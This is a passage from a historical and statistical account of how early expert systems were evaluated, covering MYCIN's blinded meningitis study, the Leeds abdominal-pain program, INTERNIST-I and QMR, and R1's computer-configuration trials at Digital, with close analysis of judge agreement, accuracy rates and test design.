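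Approval was again about 75%, although the team had refined the rules considerably since the first study. Perhaps the refinements had not helped, or the judges were marking the program down because it was a program. The team also wondered whether specialists disagreed so much that nobody could score above 75%. They could not tell these explanations apart from either study, because the judges had not rated any human prescribers.

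### The blinded study

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) made both of the missing changes in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. The judges rated people's answers alongside the program's, and they were blinded, meaning they didn't know the source of each answer, so it could not influence their verdicts.

The subject this time was meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The ten had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. A detailed summary of each case covered the history, examination, laboratory data and hospital course up to the start of treatment. MYCIN received only the information in these summaries, and the researchers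 did not change the program.

Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a physician in training) and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. None of them worked on MYCIN. They could consult any reference book and had no time limit. Their prescriptions, MYCIN's and the treatment each patient had actually received at the county hospital made up the ten prescriptions for each case, 100 in all.

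The researchers put the prescriptions into a standard format and sent them in random order to eight specialists at other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis. For each case, the judges wrote down their own choice and then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. With fewer questions and a quicker checklist, the team finished in less than half the time of the previous evaluation.

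The table gives the results of Yu and colleagues, with "equivalent" and "acceptable alternative" both counted as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
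| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The judges' ratings differed significantly among the ten prescribers (p < 0.01). The student came last, well below most of the specialists, so the ratings at least partly reflected competence. They support the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on these ten cases, but not that it was the best prescriber. MYCIN led the best human by two ratings in 80, or 2.5 percentage points, and chance alone would typically move such a gap by seven or eight points, even if all the ratings were independent. In the number of cases that most judges accepted, MYCIN tied with the county hospital's physicians.

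That result was still impressive, and it changed how the team saw its earlier scores. No faculty member won approval from a majority of the judges in more than half the cases. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that faculty received "at best a 70-80% rating", although none scored above 62.5% in the published table. By either figure, no faculty member reached the original target of 90%. Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, warned evaluators against a "superhuman human" fallacy, and the 90% target is a good example of it.

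Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success largely to its knowledge of one disease, meningitis. They considered that knowledge more comprehensive than most physicians'. MYCIN also checked systematically for rare causes. In one case, a subtle clue to tuberculosis was a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission. Another case called for two antifungal drugs, one at a low dose, a combination recommended only in recent issues of specialist journals. This plausibly explains how a narrow focus can improve performance, but the study could not test the explanation because it included no broader program.

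### Effective drugs that the judges rejected

The last column of the table is based instead on whether each prescription would have worked against the organism the patient had, which doctors knew by the time of the study. The prescriptions from MYCIN, three of the faculty members and the county hospital's physicians would have worked in every case. Five of the nine human prescribers chose drugs that would not have worked in a case of tuberculous meningitis, and the student's choices would also have failed in two other cases.

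Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was safe. A program that misses a treatable organism in a quarter of cases would still have a more than 5% chance of missing none in ten. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation, and explained that each judge already had 100 prescriptions to rate. They say tests on several hundred other cases confirmed the program's competence, but they give no scores.

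Prescriptions that covered the organism did not always satisfy the judges. Faculty 5 never missed a treatable organism, yet the judges accepted only 42.5% of that specialist's prescriptions. Faculty 1 missed one and had the highest rating of any human. The county hospital's physicians never missed either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A prescriber can avoid nearly all misses by using many drugs at once, but the extra drugs can cause side effects and new infections. An evaluation that checked only whether the organism was covered would not count these harms.

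MYCIN failed to win a majority of the judges in three cases, and in each it had prescribed penicillin alone. For one patient, who had meningococcal meningitis, four judges made the same choice. The other four would have added a second antibiotic, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory identified the organism, and they judged MYCIN's prescription unacceptable. In the other two cases, most judges preferred two drugs. Penicillin would have worked against the organism in all three cases. The disagreement seems to have been over how many other possibilities a physician should cover while waiting for the laboratory, and knowing what the patient had does not settle that question.

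### How often the specialists agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, went back to the 800 ratings to see how often the judges had agreed. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time, averaged over every possible pair.

Letsinger also found that at least six of the eight judges took the same side on only 47 prescriptions. The other 53 had no two-thirds majority either way. If the judges had tossed coins, about 71 would have had no such majority, so the specialists agreed more often than chance, though not by a wide margin.

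Some agreement happens by luck, and the table's totals allow a rough estimate of how much was left over. This is a new calculation from the published figures, not one of Letsinger's. The judges marked 428 of the 800 ratings acceptable, or 53.5%. Two judges who each approved that share at random would agree with probability

0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.502

The actual agreement was 0.591. As a share of the possible improvement on chance, that is

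(0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.18

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Elsewhere, the reanalysis gives an average approval of 58.5%, which would lower the estimate to 0.16. Both estimates are low for eight judges who had all published on the disease. If every prescription had a true verdict and the judges erred independently, this level of agreement would mean that each judge was wrong on about 29% of the ratings, and that the gaps between prescribers in the table are less than half their real size.

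Letsinger looked for a cause that the team could correct, but carelessness explained little. In 15 ratings a judge had rejected a prescription identical to their own, and in 22 a judge had given different marks to identical treatments, for a total of 37 out of 800 (4.6%). Some of those may not have been slips, because the forms also showed doses, and judges sometimes seem to have marked down a treatment for its dose although they had been told to consider only the drug.

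The disagreement ran through the whole study rather than coming from a few odd cases or prescribers. Differences in strictness do not explain it, because pairs of judges who approved similar proportions of prescriptions agreed with each other no more than other pairs did (the rank correlation was 0.04). There were traces of rival schools of thought. Three judges tended to side with one another, as did two others, but another judge agreed more than average with all five.

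One objection to the 59.1% figure is that it counts some disputes several times. If four prescribers recommend the same drugs and two judges differ over them, the calculation records four disagreements instead of one. Letsinger therefore grouped prescriptions that were the same for practical purposes. The ten prescribers gave an average of 4.2 distinct therapies per case, ranging from two to six. The judges were therefore assessing about 42 different answers, so the 800 ratings contain less independent evidence than their number suggests.

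The grouping also let Letsinger evaluate the judges themselves. In 71 of 80 instances, a judge's own choice matched a therapy on the list, so the other seven judges had in effect already rated it. On average, the judges accepted 69.9% of their colleagues' choices. Four of the eight judges scored higher than the best of the ten prescribers, which was MYCIN in the published table. MYCIN's lead over "any of the nine human prescribers" therefore does not show that it outperformed specialists in general.

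The comparison may overstate how well the judges did. Each was supposed to write down a treatment before turning the page to see the ten prescriptions, but nothing prevented them from looking first. Seeing the list could have reminded a judge of an option or led them to reject one, and the Stanford prescribers had no such help. The higher agreement on the judges' own choices also suggests that much of the disagreement was about therapies that none of them had recommended.

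The choice of cases also made agreement harder. In six of the ten, a stain of the spinal fluid had shown no organism, so the prescribers had to work from the clinical picture. Yu and colleagues thought routine cases would probably have produced more consensus. The 59.1% is therefore best read as a figure for hard cases, although those are the cases on which a physician is most likely to want advice.

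### What the limits on the task made possible

MYCIN's narrow domain made it much easier to evaluate blind. Everyone worked from the same summary, and every answer consisted of a few drugs and doses. The researchers could therefore hide who had written each prescription and list the program's alongside those of a professor and a student. A long consultation in the prescriber's own words would have been much harder to disguise.

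The limits also made it practical to repeat the test with a modified program. Two members of the group, Clancey and Cooper, varied the precision of the certainty factors attached to MYCIN's rules and found that its decisions on the meningitis cases hardly changed across a wide range of precision. The weak theory behind those numbers seems to have done little harm to the advice, which depended more on the content of the rules.

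Eight specialists judged the same ten summaries with a choice of three verdicts, yet they disagreed about 40% of the time on what was acceptable. The task restricted what the program received and what it could reply, but it didn't settle how much risk a physician should take with a patient who has not yet been diagnosed, and the judges differed on that. The narrow task made their disagreement easy to measure but did not remove it. The team likewise observed that people tend to build expert systems "precisely for those domains in which decisions are highly judgmental".

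Blinding also kept the study from examining MYCIN's reasoning, even though a record of that reasoning was one of the program's main attractions. The judges saw only drugs and doses, because printing the rules would have revealed which prescriptions came from the program. Chandrasekaran wanted evaluators to look at a system's intermediate conclusions as well as its final answer, partly because the structure of its reasoning may show how well the approach would work in a larger domain, which a score for the final prescription does not show.

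### Why MYCIN stayed out of the clinic

The blinded study was a success, but MYCIN never entered routine use. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps in developing an expert system, from first design to general release. The fourth is a formal test of the quality of the system's decisions. The fifth is to find out whether the intended users will accept it, and according to the chapter, essentially no expert system had been formally assessed for user acceptance.

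MYCIN's developers expected it to fail at that step. They explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that physicians often chose antibiotics badly but seemed satisfied with their own methods, so they had little reason to ask for help. A physician who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy.

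Part of the inconvenience came from the restrictions that made the program workable. To avoid the problem of understanding ordinary English, the developers had MYCIN ask all the questions and accept answers of a word or two. A physician who knew the crucial fact about a patient therefore had to wait for the program to ask for it. A visiting researcher, Alain Bonnet, built an addition called BAOBAB that would accept a description of the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough to go into MYCIN.

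The team had its own reasons to stop developing MYCIN. The rules needed to cover more infections, but two of the physicians who supplied the medical knowledge were leaving Stanford. Funding for more rules was hard to get because the program was already large and competent. The computer scientists had also found flaws in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on those in a new system. From late 1978 the team kept MYCIN only for demonstrations and student projects. Within five years a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's recommendations were out of date.

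None of the three studies measured whether physicians prescribed better with MYCIN's help than without it, which Miller regards as the ultimate test of such a system. A program can match specialists in an evaluation and still have no effect on patient care if physicians don't consult it.

The team planned its next program, ONCOCIN, around the clinic's routine. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, where written protocols already set out most of the treatment rules. Physicians entered data in any order on a screen that looked like the paper form they had previously filled in, and a session took five to seven minutes. The program went into limited use at Stanford's oncology clinic in May 1981.

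## Test-case studies of narrow and broad diagnosis programs

Evaluators of a program that only names diseases may not need a panel of specialists like the one that rated MYCIN's prescriptions, because surgeons and pathologists can often establish what disease a patient had. Researchers had been testing such programs since the 1960s. Most covered a single complaint, and a few covered all of internal medicine. The narrow programs tended to score higher, but the tests also differed in other ways that affect scores.

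### The Leeds program for abdominal pain

Around 1970 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program for one common emergency, abdominal pain that began within the past week. It chose among seven causes: appendicitis, diverticular disease, a perforated ulcer, an inflamed gallbladder, a blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no cause. It is a borderline expert system, because its knowledge consisted of frequencies counted from patients' records instead of specialists' rules. It combined them by Bayes' theorem:

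P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / P(S)

P(D) is the proportion of patients with the complaint who have disease D, P(S | D) is the proportion of patients with D who have the findings S, and P(S) is the proportion of all patients with the complaint who have those findings. The program used these values to calculate the probability of each disease given the findings, and listed the most probable first.

According to Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the team first checked how much clinicians differed in interpreting each item, and dropped the items on which they differed too much. It also tried replacing the counted frequencies with clinicians' estimates. *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, a review of 58 tested programs by Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), reports an accuracy of 82.2% with the estimates, compared with 91.1% with frequencies counted from the records.

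The main trial included 304 patients at the Leeds General Infirmary in 1971. The researchers entered the findings that the registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, had recorded on first seeing the patient, and they kept the program's answer from the clinical team. The gold standard was the final diagnosis, which usually came from an operation. The program's first choice was right for 279 patients (91.8%). The most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 79.6%, although that doctor often arrived hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, while the senior doctors did so in 27.

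Eight patients had a disease that was not on the program's list, and for two others the doctors could not agree on what to enter. The team counted all ten as failures. Without them, the accuracy would have been 94.9%.

The task was easier than these figures suggest, because 149 of the patients had non-specific pain. A program that always gave this diagnosis would have been right in 49% of cases. The gold standard was also weaker for these patients, since the diagnosis often meant only that they had recovered and gone home.

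### The same program in other hospitals

In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986), Adams, Chan, de Dombal and colleagues tested the program with over 250 doctors at eight hospitals. They compared 4,075 patients seen before the hospitals had the program with 12,662 seen afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. The share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

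The program itself did much worse than in the first trial. Its first choice was right in 68.2% of 5,739 cases. Adding the cases that doctors had thought too obvious for the computer brings this to just over 70%.

Paper forms produced much of the doctors' improvement. In four of the hospitals, some doctors received only a structured form for recording the patient's history and signs, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Those who had both the form and the computer reached 64.8%, and adding feedback on past performance raised accuracy to 68% or more. Part of the gain may also have come from doctors leaving fewer diagnoses blank, since a blank counted as an error and the share of blanks fell from 14% to 2%.

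Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, compared with 65% for the clinicians. Sutton concluded that programs using Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. In a review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), Sutton criticized earlier studies for poor design and selective reporting, and argued that future work should concentrate on forms and feedback. That recommendation goes further than the figures from the eight hospitals support, since Adams and colleagues estimated that forms and computers had contributed about equally there.

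Hasman says the program was hard to transfer because doctors elsewhere understood some of the terms differently and because hospitals with other referral habits see a different mix of diseases. If a set of findings is four times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain, the odds of appendicitis over non-specific pain among the 1971 Leeds patients are 4 × 85/149, or about 2.3 to 1. In a hospital that sees six patients with non-specific pain for each one with appendicitis, the same findings give odds of 4 to 6, so appendicitis is the less likely of the two. A program that still used the Leeds frequencies would continue to diagnose appendicitis there.

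Good results did not guarantee continued use. In *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) followed a system introduced in seven health districts in north-west England in 1987. Only two districts still used it routinely after 12 months. The others lacked support from consultants and clerical staff, and junior doctors disliked the system. Consulting it took about five minutes, which Hasman considers far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day.

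### INTERNIST-I and the whole of internal medicine

Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a physician, developed INTERNIST-I at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s. From the start, they intended it to cover all of internal medicine. By 1982 its knowledge base contained over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and had taken 15 person-years to build.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) explains how the program scores a disease by converting three ratings to points. Each finding in the disease's profile has an evoking strength, which measures how strongly it suggests the disease, and a frequency, which measures how often patients with the disease have it. Each finding also has an import, the degree to which it needs an explanation in any patient.

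Suppose a patient has jaundice, spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin, and clumps of protein called Mallory bodies in a liver biopsy. For alcoholic hepatitis these earn 4, 10 and 20 points. The patient has no fever, which most people with the disease do have, so the program subtracts 15. It subtracts another 10 for a finding of medium import that the disease does not explain:

4 + 10 + 20 − 15 − 10 = 9

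A disease's total matters only relative to the totals of competing diseases. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. The program accepts the leading disease if it has no competitor or is at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. Otherwise, it asks more questions. After accepting a disease, it sets aside the findings that the disease explains and starts again on the rest, so it can diagnose several diseases in one patient.

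The team tested the program on clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which a physician reasons through a difficult real case before a pathologist reveals the answer. The team went through the first 42 cases of 1969 and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. These 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses in total. The table compares the program with the clinicians who had treated the patients and the experts who discussed the cases.

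| Result | INTERNIST-I | Treating clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative (top of an unresolved list) | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| All correct diagnoses, out of 43 | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program did almost as well as the treating clinicians but much worse than the discussants. This was a strong performance on cases that a journal had selected partly for their difficulty. The clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11 of the 18 diseases that the program missed.

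However, the test left out 23 of the 42 cases because the program's knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis in each. Miller and colleagues thought it unfair to include these cases, and said the excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the others. But a physician with an undiagnosed patient cannot know whether the disease is in the knowledge base. The team estimated that the knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If the program identifies 58% of the diagnoses it covers and none of the others, it identifies about 41–44% of all major diagnoses.

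Miller and colleagues said that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for clinical use. Its most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it treated low blood potassium as an effect of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Low potassium helps cause that condition, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The program also could not withdraw a diagnosis when contrary evidence arrived, or reason about time or anatomy. In another case it could not tell whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis. The team planned to reorganise the knowledge base around causes and wanted a trial on new patients that would also measure cost and danger.

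The program's breadth contributed to some of these faults. The Leeds program, by contrast, picked one cause for the whole illness, so it never had to divide a patient's findings among several diseases.

### Scoring a list of diagnoses

Later programs for internal medicine usually gave the physician a ranked list of diagnoses. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, compared four commercial programs: Iliad, Meditel, QMR (which grew out of INTERNIST-I), and DXplain (which researchers have since compared with language models). Ten specialists summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable. No program did best on every measure. Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, and on average only 19% to 37% of the listed diagnoses were relevant.

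Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, examined seven scores for the same cases. Two record whether the correct disease is anywhere on the program's list and whether it is in the top ten. Relevance is the share of the program's list that specialists consider relevant, and comprehensiveness is the share of the specialists' own list that the program includes. The other three cover the length of the program's list, any worthwhile diagnoses it adds to the specialists' list, and whether the program's knowledge base contains the correct disease.

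These scores can easily rank two programs differently. Suppose the specialists list eight reasonable diagnoses. One program offers four diseases, three of them on the specialists' list, and a second offers 20, five of them on the list. The first program has better relevance (75% against 25%), but the second has better comprehensiveness (63% against 38%). Only the second names the correct disease, and it does so in twelfth place, so neither program has it in the top ten. A physician who wants a reminder of forgotten possibilities may prefer the second program, while one who would order tests for everything on the list should be more wary of it. Theories of language generation describe a similar conflict between validity and breadth.

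In the real data, the programs tended to find the correct disease when their lists were more comprehensive, but longer lists were not more likely to contain the correct disease. The relation between list length and relevance differed between programs, so relevance cannot replace the other scores.

The specialists' lists were incomplete too. Each program suggested an average of about two diagnoses per case that the specialists had not considered but accepted as relevant. An automatic checker using only the original lists would have marked these as errors, although such reminders are one of the main reasons to consult a program. Specialists had to judge the output more because of its form than because of the size of the field. INTERNIST-I covered the same field, but its evaluators scored only the diseases that it concluded or ranked first, so they could mostly rely on the pathologists' findings.

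In a test of QMR at a Calgary hospital, the success rate depended heavily on how far down the program's list the correct diagnosis could be and still count. Researchers screened the charts of 1,144 consecutive patients and found 154 who had arrived with an undiagnosed illness and eventually received a firm diagnosis. Two physicians who had not helped develop QMR entered the findings separately, without knowing the diagnoses. The correct disease was among the top five in 40% of cases for one physician and 36% for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was first in 23% of cases and somewhere on the list in 65%, though for one woman with a pelvic abscess it ranked 156th of more than 200.

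QMR's knowledge base lacked the patient's disease in 17 of the 154 cases. Leaving these cases out, as the INTERNIST-I team had done, raises the two rates to 45% and 41%. A developer can use the higher rates to judge whether the program reasons well about diseases it covers, but a physician deciding whether to consult it needs the lower ones.

### What physicians gained

A program that lists the right disease helps a patient only if the physician picks it from the list. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) gave 216 faculty physicians, residents and final-year medical students nine difficult cases each, to diagnose first alone and then with one of two programs, QMR or Iliad. Their own lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before they consulted the program and 45.4% after. They added it in 232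 cases and dropped it in 117, so they lost about one correct diagnosis for every two they gained. Students benefited most, and QMR helped more than Iliad. Nobody reconsidered a case without a program, so a second look alone may account for some of the gain.

*Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999) found that 108 physicians using QMR did better on easier cases and on cases where it could supply better information. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, and could use a helpful suggestion even when it appeared among irrelevant ones. The study had no comparison group without the program, and the 117 lost diagnoses in the other experiment suggest that users do not always ignore bad advice.

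### Did breadth lower accuracy?

| Program and place | Scope | Cases | What counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds program, Leeds | Abdominal pain | 304 emergency patients | First choice | 92% |
| Leeds program, eight hospitals | Abdominal pain | 5,739 emergency patients | First choice | 68% |
| INTERNIST-I | Internal medicine | 43 diagnoses in 19 published cases | Definite, or top of the list | 58% |
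| Four commercial programs | Internal medicine | 105 difficult cases | On the list | 52–71% |
| QMR, Calgary | Internal medicine | 154 undiagnosed patients | In the top five | 36–40% |

The Leeds program's accuracy ranged from 92% at its home hospital to 48% in Scotland, with no change in scope. That range is wider than the range across all the broad programs in the table. The more than twofold difference in accuracy between the first and last rows may therefore not be due to scope alone.

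The broad programs were mostly tested on cases that specialists or journal editors had picked as difficult, while the Leeds trial took nearly every emergency patient with the complaint. Comparing each program with doctors on the same patients partly corrects for this difference. The Leeds program was 12 percentage points more accurate than the senior doctors in Leeds, but 6 to 17 points less accurate than the clinicians in Scotland. INTERNIST-I was 7 points less accurate than the treating clinicians. By this measure, the narrow program did better than the broad one in Leeds and about as badly or worse in Scotland.

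A program's results can depend as much on the information it receives, and who enters it, as on the program's scope. In the Calgary test, QMR received only what the hospital's consultant knew when the patient arrived. In a different test, QMR received all the final information on 27 published cases and listed the correct disease in its top five 93% of the time. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* reports that the suggestions from ISABEL, a broad program for children's diseases, included the final diagnosis in 95% of test cases, but one of ISABEL's developers had entered the findings.

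The Leeds program's short list also made guessing easier. Always answering "non-specific pain" would have been right for nearly half of the Leeds patients, while always answering "pulmonary embolism" in Calgary would have been right for only 12 of 154 patients (8%).

The best evidence that breadth itself lowers accuracy comes from changing the scope of a single program. Hasman reports that the Leeds program performed worse when developers extended it to gynaecological disorders, indigestion and other conditions, and that de Dombal came to believe a program should handle a single clinical problem where possible. Hasman gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

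Rogers and colleagues also thought that the number and type of diseases were probably the main reason accuracy varied between studies. The choice of algorithm mattered less. Ten statistical methods applied to the same data differed in accuracy by only 13 percentage points, while programs using Bayes' theorem on different problems ranged from 57% to 100%. One of the programs that scored 100% had to separate two bowel diseases, Crohn's disease and proctocolitis. The program that scored 57% also had a very short list, but it had to distinguish four lung diseases that share many symptoms: asthma, asthmatic bronchitis, chronic bronchitis and emphysema.

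## R1 at Digital: from a 50-order test to daily use

R1, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, stayed in routine use far longer than the Leeds program did in most districts that adopted it. Digital formally tested R1 in late 1979 and then collected reports of its mistakes in daily use. The error rates in the test and in daily use were probably about the same, though many people at the company thought R1 did far worse in daily use.

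### Configuring a computer

Digital let customers choose from a long list of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Before a plant could build one, a technical editor worked out where each part would go. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs. In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott (1981) describes how he took up the problem at Carnegie Mellon in December 1978.

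R1 started from an order for a VAX-11/780 computer, which typically had about 90 components, such as cabinets, disk drives and cables. It added whatever was missing and produced diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. For example, one master tape drive could control up to seven slave drives, so if an order had too many slaves, R1 added a part that turned one of them into a master.

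Digital supported about 420 components for this machine. McDermott (1980) estimates in the technical report *R1* that a configurer needed eight facts about each, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could control. That came to over 3,300 facts, which R1 kept in a database. Of its 772 rules, 480 dealt with configuration and the rest with general chores such as counting parts and printing the results.

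Under a typical rule, R1 put a power supply in a cabinet if a module there needed one, one was available and there was room for it. Another rule had the same conditions but applied only to one type of module, which also needed a particular voltage regulator. When both rules applied, R1 used the more specific one, so McDermott could add an exception without rewriting the general rule.

Unlike MYCIN, R1 worked forwards from the order, one decision at a time. It almost never had to undo a decision, because McDermott could arrange the steps so that each one affected only decisions not yet made. For instance, R1 assigned boxes to cabinets before it put modules in the boxes, because the distance along the cable limited where a module could go. People doing the same job often made decisions in the wrong order and had to go back.

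One step didn't follow this scheme. R1 had to fit certain modules into limited space while keeping them close to the best electrical sequence, and nobody knows a general way to solve such packing problems without trying alternatives. In a sample of 20 orders, R1's first arrangement worked for 18, and the other two took three attempts each.

The task had firm limits on its inputs, and its rules were much less open to dispute than MYCIN's. But McDermott had no simple test for whether a configuration was complete, since that depended on detailed knowledge of every part. Digital had no program to check R1's output, so it had to ask experts. Whether a cable was too short didn't depend on the experts' opinions, though, and the technicians had a good chance of noticing if it was.

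### Starting with the smaller problem

Digital had a bigger and more serious configuration problem with its PDP-11 computers, and McDermott almost started with that one. The PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components, and the constraints on combining them were more ambiguous. McDermott later thought that if he had started with the PDP-11, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

McDermott's account of the company makes this plausible, though nobody can test it. Digital would not pay for the work until it had seen a prototype. Even then its managers were cautious, and McDermott thought a few determined opponents could have ended the project. Configuring the VAX was a hard enough problem to be worth automating but small enough for R1 to improve visibly within months.

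R1 eventually handled PDP-11s. According to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that summarises a 1984 account by Judith Bachant and McDermott, R1 configured its first PDP-11s in 1982 and by November 1983 could configure every system that Digital sold in significant volume. An expert system could therefore do the larger task, at least if it already worked on a smaller one and there were staff to extend it.

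### The 50-order test

McDermott demonstrated the prototype in April 1979. It had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. He suggested that an adequate version might take four or five months, and this became a commitment to deliver, by the end of September, a program that configured at least 75% of orders correctly. By then R1 had about 750 rules. The roughly 500 added rules covered special situations, and there were twice as many of them as the basic task had needed. The experts had assured McDermott that they had told him everything relevant, but they often recalled an exception only when they saw R1 get it wrong.

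In October and November, Digital tested whether R1 could replace its human configurers. Six experts checked R1's results on the 50 most recently booked orders, a fairly representative sample of current work. The first order took them eight hours, the second took two, and the remaining 48 took about one hour each. The total was about 58 hours, or nearly 350 hours of expert time if all six worked on every order.

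The experts found 12 mistakes. They went through the orders in groups of ten, and after each group McDermott corrected the rules and a Digital engineer corrected the component data. R1 then reran the faulty orders along with the next group. By the end it had configured all 50 correctly.

R1 greatly impressed the experts. Ten of its 12 mistakes concerned details that the human configurers didn't work out at all, so by the standard of the existing job, R1 had made two mistakes in 50 orders. The experts also pointed out that people have lapses of attention too. Digital decided to start using R1 in at least one assembly plant and to extend it to others as soon as possible.

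### Problem reports from the plants

R1 began regular work in January 1980. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became its "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before passing them to the technicians. In his April report, McDermott wrote that experts had examined R1's output for over 300 orders since the test and had found all but nine configurations acceptable. In a conference paper also titled *R1*, he wrote that the system's configurations were "consistently adequate" as of June.

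Digital introduced a form for reporting problems, and from May to the end of the year the plants filled one in for about 40% of the orders R1 processed. After the test, people at Digital had expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right before long, and McDermott says its performance disturbed many of them.

The same engineer examined each report and decided what had gone wrong. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes:

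- an incorrect component description in the database
- an incorrect rule
- a missing rule
- an error in the order as somebody had entered it
- a mistake by the person reporting the problem, when R1's configuration was fine

The first three classes are faults in R1's data or rules. If each class made up exactly a fifth of the reports, the share of orders with such a fault was

40% × 3/5 = 24%

R1 had made 12 mistakes in the 50 test orders, which is also 24%. By both measures, it was right about 76% of the time, almost exactly the rate McDermott had promised.

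Such a close match is partly luck. "Fairly evenly" is imprecise, and if the three classes made up anywhere from half to 70% of the reports, the rate in use was between 20% and 28%. The calculation also assumes that each report concerned a different order and that the plants reported every fault, though they may well have missed some. For the test, it assumes that the 12 mistakes affected 12 different orders. The conference paper describes them as "12 pieces of errorful knowledge", and one order could reveal two of these, or one piece could cause mistakes in several orders. Even if 12 of the 50 orders were faulty, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 13% to 38%.

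One report in five, or about 8% of all orders, came from someone who worked with the machines every day but mistook a correct configuration for a wrong one. Judges thus made mistakes even on a task with definite rules, although here an engineer could settle the question by checking the parts.

### Did the test mislead Digital?

The 12 mistakes in the 50-order test gave Digital reason to doubt that R1 would reach 90% accuracy in use. If they fell in 12 different orders, a program that was right 90% of the time would do that badly only about three times in a thousand. If they fell in only eight orders, such a program would do that badly about one time in eight, so the result would be less conclusive, but it would still give no reason to expect 90%.

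That expectation makes more sense if people at Digital looked at the end of the test, when all 50 orders were correct, or counted only the two mistakes that mattered by human standards. McDermott doesn't say whether they did either. But, as with MYCIN's old cases, getting the same orders right on a rerun was little evidence that R1 would get new ones right. By the 3/n rule, R1 would have had to configure about 30 new orders in a row without a fault, all after its last correction, for Digital to be confident that it was right at least 90% of the time.

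Correcting the 12 mistakes may have improved R1 very little. Suppose R1's faults were 240 separate gaps in its knowledge, each affecting one order in a thousand. Together they would spoil about 24% of orders. Fixing 12 of them would lower the rate to just under 23%, even though every order in the test would now be correct.

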